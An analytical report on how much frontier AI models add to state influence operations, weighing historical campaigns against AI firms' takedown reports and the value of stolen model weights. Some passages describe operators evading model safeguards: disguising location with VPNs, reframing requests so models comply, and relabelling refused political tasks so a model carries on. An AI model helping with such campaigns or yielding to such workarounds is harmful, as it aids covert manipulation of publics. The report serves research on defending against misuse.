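# How much frontier AI models add to state influence operations, and what stolen model weights would change

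## What influence operations are and what marginal uplift means

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public or political debate that relies at least partly on hiding who is behind it. Governments run them against foreign publics and their own citizens, and parties, companies and lone activists run them too. The practice is older than the internet, but much of it now happens through social media accounts, messaging groups and websites that pose as something they are not. Many operators also use AI models to write, translate and plan, which raises the question of how much the best models add to what they could do anyway.

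Researchers have never agreed on how to define influence operations. Wanless and Pamment (2019) noted the lack of a common terminology in *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*, and definitions still differ in scope. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI models will help with such campaigns, counts only coordinated activity by one state aimed at public opinion in another, so it excludes a government that deceives its own voters. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a broader definition: any covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, whoever makes it and whether or not the message is true. This includes a true story spread by people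 posing as locals, but not a false one that a foreign ministry publishes under its own name. The aim doesn't have to be persuasion. Some operations try to rouse people who already agree, and others try to draw attention away from an awkward story by flooding the discussion with other content.

### The stages of an operation

CSET's *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns* compares a campaign to digital marketing with malicious intent. Operators study an audience, set up personas and accounts, produce a steady flow of content, amplify it, argue with real users, and finally change minds or get people to act. For example, a government might want the parliament of a neighbouring country to reject a defence treaty.

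1. Planning: officials choose an audience, farmers near a proposed military base, and a message, that the base will ruin the water supply.
2. Producing content: writers draft articles, posts and memes in the local language.
3. Building accounts and outlets: technicians register a fake regional news site and 200 social media profiles that pose as residents.
4. Distributing: the site publishes the articles, and the profiles post links in local groups.
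5. Reaching real people: some farmers see the posts, and a few pass them on.
6. Changing attitudes: some of those readers turn against the treaty who otherwise would not have.
7. Changing votes or policy: enough constituents complain that several legislators switch sides and the treaty fails.

The operators control only the first four steps, and some of the effect is lost at every step. Many posts reach nobody, and many readers are unmoved by the posts they see. No outsider sees the whole chain. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, explains that the company, whose Claude models are used in many such campaigns, may catch an operation while the operators are still building it but loses sight of it once it goes live. A social media company usually first notices the material when it is already circulating. Neither company can see whether the material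 changes a reader's mind.

The chain is also less orderly than a numbered list suggests, because an operation that investigators expose at step four can still do harm. People who learn that some of their online neighbours were fake may start to doubt the real ones. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* treats this loss of trust as a separate route to impact that doesn't require good writing or persuading readers.

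### Three ways to use a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer. An operator can use a model through the developer's service, by downloading weights the developer has released, or by stealing weights the developer has kept private.

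When operators use a company's service, every request passes through the developer's systems. The developer can keep records, ban accounts and train the model to refuse. Operators work around this by disguising themselves. Claude is not available in Iran, yet Anthropic found three Iranian state-aligned operations that had signed up with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Models also refuse inconsistently. Quelle and colleagues tested 17 models from 8 providers, framing their requests in four ways, and found that operators could co-opt most of the models at least some of the time. This is good evidence that access is easy, but weaker evidence that frontier models could substantially aid real campaigns, because a test of compliance does not compare the result with what an operator could produce by other means.

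An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Nobody monitors how people use it, users can remove its safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot recall it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the usual gap at several months.

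A stolen copy would give its holder the same freedom that freely available models offer, but over a model the developer meant to keep to itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. A thief would gain two things that should be measured separately: whatever the stolen model does better than freely available ones, and escape from the developer's supervision, which those models already offer.

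### Marginal uplift and the choice of baseline

Marginal uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with a given model and what it would achieve with its best available alternative:

U = Y(with the model) − Y(with the actor's best alternative)

Y is the outcome of interest, such as posts written per month on a fixed budget. The baseline is the alternative to the frontier model, which might be no AI at all, an open-weight model, a domestically built model, or disguised use of a commercial service. Because the formula uses the best of these alternatives, U can never exceed the gain over any one of them. An analyst who compares a frontier model with no AI, when the operator has a decent free model available, will overstate what the frontier model adds.

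Suppose the ten people working on the treaty campaign write 2,000 posts a month by hand, 18,000 with a free open-weight model, and 20,000 with a frontier model. The frontier model's uplift is 18,000 posts a month compared with no AI, but only 2,000 compared with the open-weight model. If the team already uses that frontier model through disguised accounts, a stolen copy would add roughly nothing to its output, though the team would no longer face refusals or bans.

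The quality of the free alternative depends on the task. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had small language models on ordinary hardware play political personas and argue online. The models produced coherent messaging, and the design of the persona explained their behaviour better than the choice of model did. If that carries over to larger models, a frontier model adds little to routine posting. However, Olejnik scored the text automatically and did not show it to an audience, so the study did not measure whether it persuades people.

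Stronger models could add more to other tasks. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa, describes models that handle many African languages badly and make factual and cultural errors that help people spot fake personas. A model with a better command of those languages would add something there that it would not add in English. The paper also discusses swarms, which are groups of AI agents that coordinate and adapt their strategy as conditions change. A stronger model would plausibly help with these, but they remain mainly experimental. Uplift also depends on the target. Quelle and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models, with one exception, were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write up well-founded claims critical of China than matched benign claims. An operator targeting the Chinese government therefore has a worse off-the-shelf alternative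 than one targeting the US government.

Using the latest free model as the baseline every time can hide a large cumulative increase. If each new release adds only 10 per cent to what operators could already do, each looks harmless on its own, yet after eight releases the operators can do more than twice as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about "marginal risk", which is the same idea applied to the release of open weights. Measuring AI's total effect on propaganda therefore requires a comparison with no AI, but someone deciding how much to spend on guarding one model should still compare it with what the likely thief can already use.

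### Kinds of uplift

"Uplift" can refer to at least six outcomes, and people discussing AI and propaganda often switch from one to another. Output is the quantity of material. Cost is the money and labour needed to produce a given quantity. Quality covers fluency, cultural fit and persuasiveness. Concealment is the ability to avoid exposure. Reach is the number of real people who encounter the material, and political effect is any resulting change in attitudes, votes or policy.

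A gain in one of these does not necessarily produce a gain in the next, as the treaty campaign shows. If each of its 200 fake profiles can post only once a day without triggering the platform's detection systems, the campaign can publish at most 6,000 posts in a 30-day month, however many it writes. If each published post gets three views from real people, that limits the campaign to 18,000 views a month.

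| Invented monthly figures | No AI | Open-weight model | Frontier model | Frontier uplift over no AI | Frontier uplift over open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts written | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Posts published | 2,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Views by real people | 6,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 | 0 |

With no AI, writing was the bottleneck. Either model removes it, but then the supply of believable accounts limits the operation, so the frontier model's extra 2,000 posts go unposted. The assumption behind the cap is plausible, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it.

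The cap can rise, though. Better posts might draw four views each instead of three, and a model can also help ease the distribution bottleneck. Anthropic describes an Istanbul-based firm that used Claude to build the software behind about a thousand fake accounts, including routines that made each account look established before the firm deployed it. A model that is only slightly better at writing posts could be much better at this kind of engineering, and the uplift would then be in distribution.

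A model can make an influence operation easier or harder to conceal. Investigators have often caught fake personas by a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error, and a fluent model that words each post differently removes those clues. But Olejnik argues that machine-run personas are so consistent that the consistency itself identifies them. An operator who uses a company's service also gives that company evidence. So a commercial frontier model may well provide negative uplift for concealment.

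Anthropic's working definition of uplift for cyber operations is how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. It rates influence operations by reach, on a six-category measure called the Breakout Scale. Because the cyber definition compares using a model with using no AI, a model could score high on it while adding nothing to what a freely downloadable model offers. The Breakout Scale records how far a campaign spread, but not how far it would have spread without Claude. Anthropic does make some comparisons for influence operations. For instance, it says some of the planning documents its model produced would otherwise have needed a staffed programme office, which is a claim about labour saved compared with using no AI.

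### Which actors gain

An office full of staff is exactly what some actors have and others lack, so U has no single value for a given model.

Well-resourced states already employ writers, linguists and technicians, and some have capable AI models of their own, so a frontier model gives them less uplift over what they could do without it. They also own broadcasters and established outlets, so they can put extra material in front of people where others cannot, which makes any remaining gain more valuable. It is not obvious in advance which effect is larger.

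Weaker states have the motive and some money but may lack people who can write convincingly for the target audience. An open-weight model probably closes much of that gap, which leaves less for a frontier model to add.

Contractors run influence operations for whoever pays, and give their clients deniability. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* predicted that propagandists for hire who automated their writing might gain a competitive advantage. In two of the nine influence cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, a working advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary business. Contractors also change the baseline for other actors, because a government that cannot build its own operation can hire a contractor to run one.

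Labour is the scarcest input for individuals, so AI of any kind gives them a very large uplift in output, but they are the least able to turn that output into reach. Some actors don't fit neatly into these categories. One of Anthropic's nine cases involved an exiled Iranian opposition movement with its own television and radio, making it more like a small state than an individual activist.

### Why the difference is hard to measure

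The second term in the formula describes something that did not happen, and even the first is hard to observe. In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues give two reasons why changes caused by generative AI are hard to trace. People add the technology to processes that are already complicated, so a change in the result could have many causes. Most of those processes were also poorly understood to begin with, so a change may go unnoticed.

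One review covered 86 articles and reports, published between 2019 and 2024, on the harm generative AI might do to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies on narrow topics. Several tested whether people could tell AI text from human text, which does not show whether a campaign worked.

Lai and colleagues used a workshop with 16 investigators and researchers to identify four questions that a credible study has to answer. Can it reliably detect that someone used AI? What is the baseline? Is the system controlled, like a hospital that logs each use of a model, or sprawling, like a national debate? What else influences the outcome, and how will the study account for it? All four are hard to answer for an influence operation. Output and cost are easier to measure because they are internal to the operation, and a leaked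 archive or a developer's logs may record them. Attitudes and votes are harder because they are part of a sprawling system, where a scandal or a price rise can outweigh anything a fake account does. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend narrow questions, such as how many people missed a vote because false information sent them to the wrong polling place.

They call the relation between how much an operation produces and how many people it reaches "complex and nonlinear". Even the simpler question of whether AI has increased production requires a baseline of how much operations produced before. Most of what researchers know about that baseline comes from case studies that nobody has made comparable.

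## What state campaigns achieved before generative AI

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, provides the best-documented baseline. Its staff posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 US presidential election. Congress, prosecutors and the platforms investigated it, and two teams of academics later tried to measure whether its posts changed what Americans thought or how they voted. Few other covert campaigns have been studied this closely, and for most the only evidence is a count of posts, followers and clicks.

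### The Internet Research Agency

The Russian businessman Yevgeniy Prigozhin funded and directed the agency. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the agency worked at the Kremlin's direction to damage Hillary Clinton and help Donald Trump. But most of its material was about race, immigration and guns. Only about 5 per cent of the Facebook advertisements that people saw before the election named either candidate.

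The agency had roughly 400 employees in 2015, but the US team was much smaller. The Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* put it at more than 80 people in July 2016. The best-known budget figure, about $1.25 million a month, was for all of Project Lakhta, which targeted people in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union as well as the United States, according to a criminal complaint the Department of Justice filed in 2018. Former employees said writers earned about $700 a month, or up to $1,000 on the English-language desk. If all 80 members of the US team earned the top rate, their wages would have come to $80,000 a month, about 6 per cent of the project's budget.

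Each writer had a quota. One former employee described 12-hour shifts that required five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. The non-political posts, about cakes or favourite songs, made the persona believable. Managers watched page views and clicks closely. The agency produced over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. It spent only about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements over two years, and about a quarter of them never reached anyone.

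Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts between 2015 and 2017, though many of them may have scrolled past it. Engagement is better evidence of attention, and the agency's posts drew 76.5 million likes, shares, comments and reactions on Facebook and 187 million engagements on Instagram. But a lot of that engagement came too late to affect the election. The agency's Instagram activity rose by 238 per cent after election day, and more than half of all views of its advertisements came after the vote.

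The agency also drew some people to protests. In May 2016 it used one fake page to call a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston and another to call a rally in the centre's defence, at the same place and time. Both groups turned up and shouted at each other. Promoting the two events cost $200. Facebook found about 130 events that the agency had promoted, and 62,500 users said they would attend one. Many of them probably stayed at home. MediaWell's *On Digital Disinformation and Democratic Myths* reports that barely anyone came to the anti-immigration protests that another of the agency's accounts advertised.

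### Measuring the effect on voters

To find out whether the posts changed votes, researchers need to know what individual voters saw. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimated this for 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov interviewed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. With the users' consent, the researchers collected eight months of posts from every account each user followed, 1.2 billion in all, and identified those from accounts that Twitter had linked to the agency. The study counted users as exposed to a post if it appeared in their timeline, whether or not they read it.

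One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to the agency's posts, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the average user had about 4 agency posts a day in their timeline, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user had none from the agency. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many agency posts as Democrats or independents did, so the agency mostly reached people who were going to vote for Trump anyway.

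Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views before and after the campaign, to see whether those with more exposure had changed more. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, their ideology, or how far apart they thought the two candidates were. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. For the vote, they estimated that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

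The estimated gain of 0.78 points applies to Twitter users, who made up about 21 per cent of American adults. Spread over all adults, the gain is 0.16 points. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would change by about 0.33 points. Clinton needed to win all three of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and her widest loss among them was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin, more than twice the estimated effect. This calculation assumes that Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else and that the posts had no effect on anyone who wasn't on Twitter.

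*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) found no significant association between interacting with the agency's Twitter accounts and any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. These included how warmly people felt towards the other party, how they would feel about a relative marrying one of its members, and which political accounts they followed. In October 2017 and again in November, the researchers surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter identified 4,256 agency accounts for the researchers, so they could see who had interacted with one between the surveys.

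This result is much weaker evidence than the one from 2016. In the main analysis, only 44 people had interacted with an agency account for the first time between the surveys, compared with 1,106 who had not. A simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and political messages rarely have effects near that size. Bail and colleagues also ran a two-year analysis with 213 people who had interacted with the accounts. They again detected no effect, but they measured only one outcome, a five-point question about ideology.

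Neither team could assign exposure at random, so some hidden difference between exposed and unexposed people could have masked an effect. Both studied only Twitter, although the agency got far more engagement on Instagram and Facebook. The heavily exposed users in the 2016 data were mostly committed Republicans, so that study cannot show how the same exposure would have affected undecided voters. Neither design could detect an effect that came through news coverage, because the news reaches exposed and unexposed people alike.

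### How little ordinary campaigning moves votes

Ordinary political campaigns are not good at changing votes either, which makes these null results less surprising. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments, mostly randomised, in which American campaigns contacted some voters, but not others, by post, phone, advertising or a visit. They also ran nine experiments of their own on door-to-door canvassing.

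| Contest and timing | Pooled effect on vote, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact within two months of the vote | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

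The best estimate is that campaign contact in the last two months of a general election changes the vote of about 1 person in 800. The average effect in the nine new experiments was zero, even though canvassers talked to voters face to face. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by election day voters have already heard most of what a campaign could tell them, and most people vote by the party label on the ballot. The effect is clear for ballot measures, which have no party label. Kalla and Broockman also call the effect significant in primaries, where party labels don't distinguish the candidates either, but the interval for primaries includes zero, so the evidence is less firm than they suggest.

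There are exceptions. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), a summary of the same research, describes a group that ran early experiments to find out which voters were persuadable and then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition. Few organisations can do this because it requires large experiments in the middle of a campaign.

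Twitter is a weaker tool than doorstep canvassing, and foreign operators posing as locals often have a poorer grasp of the language and culture than local canvassers. Professional campaigns could not move many votes in a presidential election, so it would be odd if the Internet Research Agency had. The same evidence suggests that foreign operators would do better in referendums or on issues that voters haven't thought much about. The earlier example, a defence treaty with a neighbouring country, is closer to a ballot measure than to a choice between Trump and Clinton. Kalla and Broockman also say that their findings don't cover changes in media coverage, and the other Russian operation of 2016 worked mainly through such changes.

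### Leaked emails and planted rumours

*Kushner Distorts Scope of Russia Interference* (2019), a FactCheck.org article on special counsel Robert Mueller's report, describes two Russian efforts in 2016. One was the social media campaign. In the other, Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, hacked people who worked on the Clinton campaign and released their documents. The GRU released emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman, through invented personas and the website WikiLeaks.

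The emails undoubtedly reached a wide audience, as major newspapers and television channels covered them for months. The chair of the Democratic National Committee resigned within days of the first large release, and moderators in two presidential debates asked Clinton about extracts from her leaked speeches. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication, argues in *Cyberwar* (2018) that the leaks probably helped Trump win by changing what journalists covered and what viewers heard in those debates.

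It is hard to test whether the leaks changed votes, because almost every voter was exposed to the same coverage, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison. WikiLeaks started publishing Podesta's emails on 7 October 2016, the same day a recording emerged of Trump boasting about groping women. Three weeks later, the FBI director announced that the bureau was reviewing new emails connected with Clinton's private server, and many voters may not have distinguished that story from the leaks. The leaks clearly changed the news, but in an election this close, their effect on votes could be anything from zero to decisive.

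The Soviet Union had relied on journalists in the same way. In 1983 its intelligence service, the KGB, used an anonymous letter in an Indian newspaper to start spreading the story that the US military had created the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The Senate Intelligence Committee calls this one of the most successful Soviet operations of the Cold War and says the story received considerable coverage in the United States and more than forty non-aligned countries.

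The belief also lasted. In a survey of African Americans that Bogart and Thorburn published in 2005, about a quarter agreed that a government laboratory had produced AIDS. But it isn't clear how much of this is due to the KGB, because some Americans already suspected their government before the Soviet story reached them. Black Americans had a strong reason to, since the US Public Health Service had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in the Tuskegee study. The AIDS story is also a misleading measure of Soviet methods because it was their most famous result. Experts told the committee that the Soviets ran more than 10,000 disinformation operations during the Cold War, and most left no comparable trace.

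### Broadcasts across borders

The strongest evidence that state propaganda can change votes comes from radio and television. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarises a review of 82 studies that compared people exposed to an operation with people who were not. The review's firmest results were for mass media over periods of four to thirty years and for social media over a few days.

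Russian television in Ukraine is the best-known example of a state campaign that affected votes. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared places in north-eastern Ukraine that could receive Russian analogue television with nearby places that could not. Reception depended on terrain and distance, which had little to do with politics. In the 2014 elections, pro-Russian parties and candidates did substantially better where the signal was available. The effect came mainly from people who already leaned towards Russia. Viewers with strong pro-Western views were harder to move, and some moved the other way.

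*Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) found that, about a decade after the war between Serbs and Croats, Croatian villages that could receive Serbian public radio gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalists and had more anti-Serb graffiti than villages that could not. Many Croats listened, mostly for the non-political programmes. The broadcaster did not intend this effect. It was making programmes for Serbs in Serbia, and their nationalism angered Croats who heard them. In Taiwan, exposure to television that favoured Beijing made people more likely to support candidates China endorsed, but Bateman and colleagues note that it backfired with viewers who already disliked China or knew the channel's connections.

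These studies show that foreign media can change votes by a detectable amount. They are less useful as evidence about influence operations, because a state broadcaster usually does not hide who it is and has its audience for years, while a fake account may have a reader's attention for a few seconds. Only 21 of the 82 studies looked at social media, and only one, by Bail and colleagues, tested whether a foreign government had used it to sway voters. The review describes it as a study of the 2016 election, but its main surveys took place a year later. So until Eady and colleagues published their results in 2023, there was almost no direct evidence on the question that had worried policymakers most since 2016.

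### Romania's annulled election

Romania had to decide without such evidence whether to let its 2024 presidential election stand. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent with pro-Russian views, came first in the opening round with about 23 per cent of the vote. Most polls had put him in single figures, and he had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

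The court acted after the president declassified intelligence documents. The documents described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, about $381,000 in payments from one man to people who promoted Georgescu, and tens of thousands of cyberattacks on election systems. They said the methods resembled Russian ones, but included no public proof that Russia ran the accounts and no estimate of how many votes the campaign won.

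The investigative outlet Snoop later reported that Romania's tax authority had traced one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu to money from the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections based solely on classified intelligence. In September 2025 prosecutors presented what they said was evidence of a long Russian interference campaign, and charged Georgescu over an alleged post-annulment plot against the constitutional order. He denies wrongdoing.

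Someone clearly paid for covert promotion on TikTok, and the videos reached a lot of people, but it is much less clear that they explain the result. The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, yet another far-right candidate, George Simion, won about 41 per cent in the first round before losing the run-off. Some of his support may have come from anger at the annulment. But his result also suggests that many Romanians wanted a candidate of this kind whatever they saw on TikTok, and that the videos may have done more to help them settle on Georgescu than to change anyone's politics.

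### How strong the sceptical case is

Jacob Shapiro, a Princeton political scientist who worked on the review of 82 studies, thinks people often overstate the impact of these campaigns. In an October 2025 talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), he argued that online campaigns aimed at other countries peaked in 2018, and that by 2023 only China and Russia were still starting new ones, while most states had turned to influencing their own citizens. Direct exposure in the United States is tiny. Russian operators are often not very competent, and the performance figures they use inflate their impact. This fits with accounts from former employees of the Internet Research Agency, who said managers there cared about page views and clicks.

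The claim about China and Russia may already be out of date, since Anthropic described three Iranian state-aligned operations in 2026. The rest of Shapiro's argument is about the size of effects. The obvious objection is that failing to measure an effect doesn't show there is none. The strength of that objection depends on the kind of effect. It is weak for votes in an American presidential election, because the 2016 study implies that the Twitter campaign had a fairly small effect at most, and decades of campaign experiments give reason to expect an effect close to zero.

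The argument that existing studies may have missed real effects is stronger for places with little research. Shapiro himself says that operations in conflict settings are almost completely unstudied, and that small short-term effects are possible on less prominent issues. Most of the research comes from a few rich democracies and one or two platforms. If a government used fake accounts to inflame an ethnic conflict in a country with few independent newspapers, the American studies would not be evidence that it had failed.

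A campaign can also do damage once people find out about it. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Internet Research Agency may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to doubt the election result. MediaWell argues that disinformation can erode the norms that restrain politicians even if it fools few voters. Such harm is plausible, but nobody has measured it well, and part of it comes from the reaction to the campaign. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) warns that foreign influence is a convenient scapegoat for domestic problems, and that leaders who blame it risk losing faith in their own public. If so, exaggerating what these campaigns achieve adds to the harm they do.

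### Why some campaigns reached people

The amount of material a campaign posted had little to do with how much attention it got. One per cent of the Russian accounts in the 2016 Twitter study produced 89 per cent of the agency's posts that appeared in people's timelines. On Facebook, two of the agency's 81 pages, one against immigration and one aimed at Black Americans, drew almost a third of all its engagement. The pages that did well had spent months attracting followers with an identity or grievance those people already cared about.

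The successful campaigns also got other people to distribute their material. By election day, ordinary users' retweets accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of exposure to foreign influence accounts on Twitter. Newspapers carried the AIDS story and the Democratic emails to audiences that the KGB and the GRU could not have reached on their own. Journalists covered the emails because they were real and newsworthy, and had much less reason to cover a fabricated post from an unknown account.

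Campaigns needed different things to reach people than to change their minds. The leaks reached nearly everyone, but researchers still can't say whether they changed the result. Russian television in Ukraine did change votes. It had a regular audience for years, and many of those viewers were already sympathetic. Most covert online campaigns had neither a regular audience nor a story that journalists wanted, and posting more would not have given them either.

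## What AI companies' takedown reports show

Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports on influence operations they found among their users. Researchers who studied the Internet Research Agency had to learn its methods from court filings and former employees' stories, but an AI company can read what an operator typed. Takedown reports are therefore the best evidence of what operators want from a model. They are much weaker evidence of how much the model helped, partly because both companies rate operations by how far they spread.

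### The Breakout Scale

Both companies use the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published in 2020 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. A rating depends mainly on how many platforms an operation uses and whether its material breaks out, meaning that people outside the operation spread it. The campaign against the defence treaty could receive any of the six ratings.

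| Category | What it requires | How the treaty campaign would get there |
|---|---|---|
| One | Activity on one platform, with no breakout | The fake profiles post on Facebook, and only other fake profiles respond |
| Two | Breakout on one platform, or activity on several platforms with no breakout | The operators add a fake news site and X accounts, but real users ignore them |
| Three | Breakout on several platforms, but only on social media | Farmers share the articles on Facebook and Telegram |
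| Four | Mainstream media carry the material | A national newspaper reports that the base will ruin the water supply |
| Five | A celebrity or other prominent figure amplifies it | A famous singer repeats the claim |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Parliament postpones the vote on the treaty |

If investigators find the profiles and the news site and see that hardly anyone has shared the articles, they rate the campaign Category Two. If they then discover that a national newspaper ran the water story, they raise the rating to Category Four, even if the newspaper article had only a few thousand readers, because the furthest breakout determines the rating. An operation whose own videos get a million views can stay in Category Two if nobody passes them on.

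A rating does not depend on whether anyone changed their mind or whether the operators used AI. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) gave low ratings to the first five operations that the company exposed. It placed none above Category Two and found that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased their audiences. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* lists two operations from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one by STOIC, a commercial company in Israel. All five mixed AI output with other material. Nimmo, who by then worked for OpenAI, said in an interview published by Michigan Public (2024)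 that AI helped operators write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem, which was getting the content to people in a way that seemed credible.

### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence cases, all of which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Actor | Use of Claude | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
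| Russian-speaking coordinator in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts and appraisals | Daily content for an FM radio station and Telegram channels | Four |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Writing and rewriting news | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology firm | Software for targeting voters and running fake accounts | About 1,000 X accounts, a fake Malaysian news site, false dossiers | Two |
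| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Drafting, translating and captioning | Articles, Telegram posts and broadcast text | None given |
| Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, personas and posts | Planning documents, and content in six languages | Three |
| One operator in Bangladesh who favoured the Awami League, a party out of power | Automated batches of fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
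| Media workers for an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Impersonation, profiling and posts | Live chats, AI-generated spokespeople, Instagram networks | Two |
| A marketer in Kenya | Turning talking points into posts | Batches of 50 posts for X | One |
| An operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, profiles and draft UN testimony | A front charity, and campaigns by about 300 fake accounts | Three |

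Across the nine cases, the operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. None used Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable classes of model, so the cases are evidence about good commercial models but not about the best ones.

Anthropic gave its highest rating to the operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital, produced daily content for the radio station Radio Lengo Songo, in coordination with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS. The operator chose the topics and talking points, which were mostly favourable to Russia and the government and hostile to France. Claude turned them into scripts and posts that read like the work of a local journalist. Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried the material. The operators got some of their content onto the national broadcaster through a deal that exchanged airtime for places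 on a Russian training programme for journalists.

Much of what Claude did in Bangui was office work. It drafted contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. It wrote criteria for scoring staff articles and recommended whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

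Claude probably had little to do with the rating. The Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017, years before Claude existed, according to All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the company. A radio station that broadcasts covert propaganda every day, and gets it into local news, is in Category Four no matter who writes the scripts. Claude may have let the station run with fewer people, but the rating does not measure that.

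LKM Company published 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of 127 per site, but had almost no audience. Every prompt specified the same format, with a fixed length and three or four internal links to raise the site's search ranking. The network took stories by real journalists and slanted them, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences. Each site had invented reporters and its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments.

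Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for the operation. It found 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of which supported the Congolese government, but no evidence that any government directed the work. These articles also exposed the network, because its sites published almost identical pieces about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025.

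Anthropic says it disrupted the operation before it could build an authentic audience. Successful pages at the Internet Research Agency did take months to attract followers, but this network had at least four months. Most of LKM's fake accounts dated from June and July 2025, and Anthropic disrupted the network in December at the earliest. Its nearly 9,000 articles also gave it plenty of chances to attract some readers.

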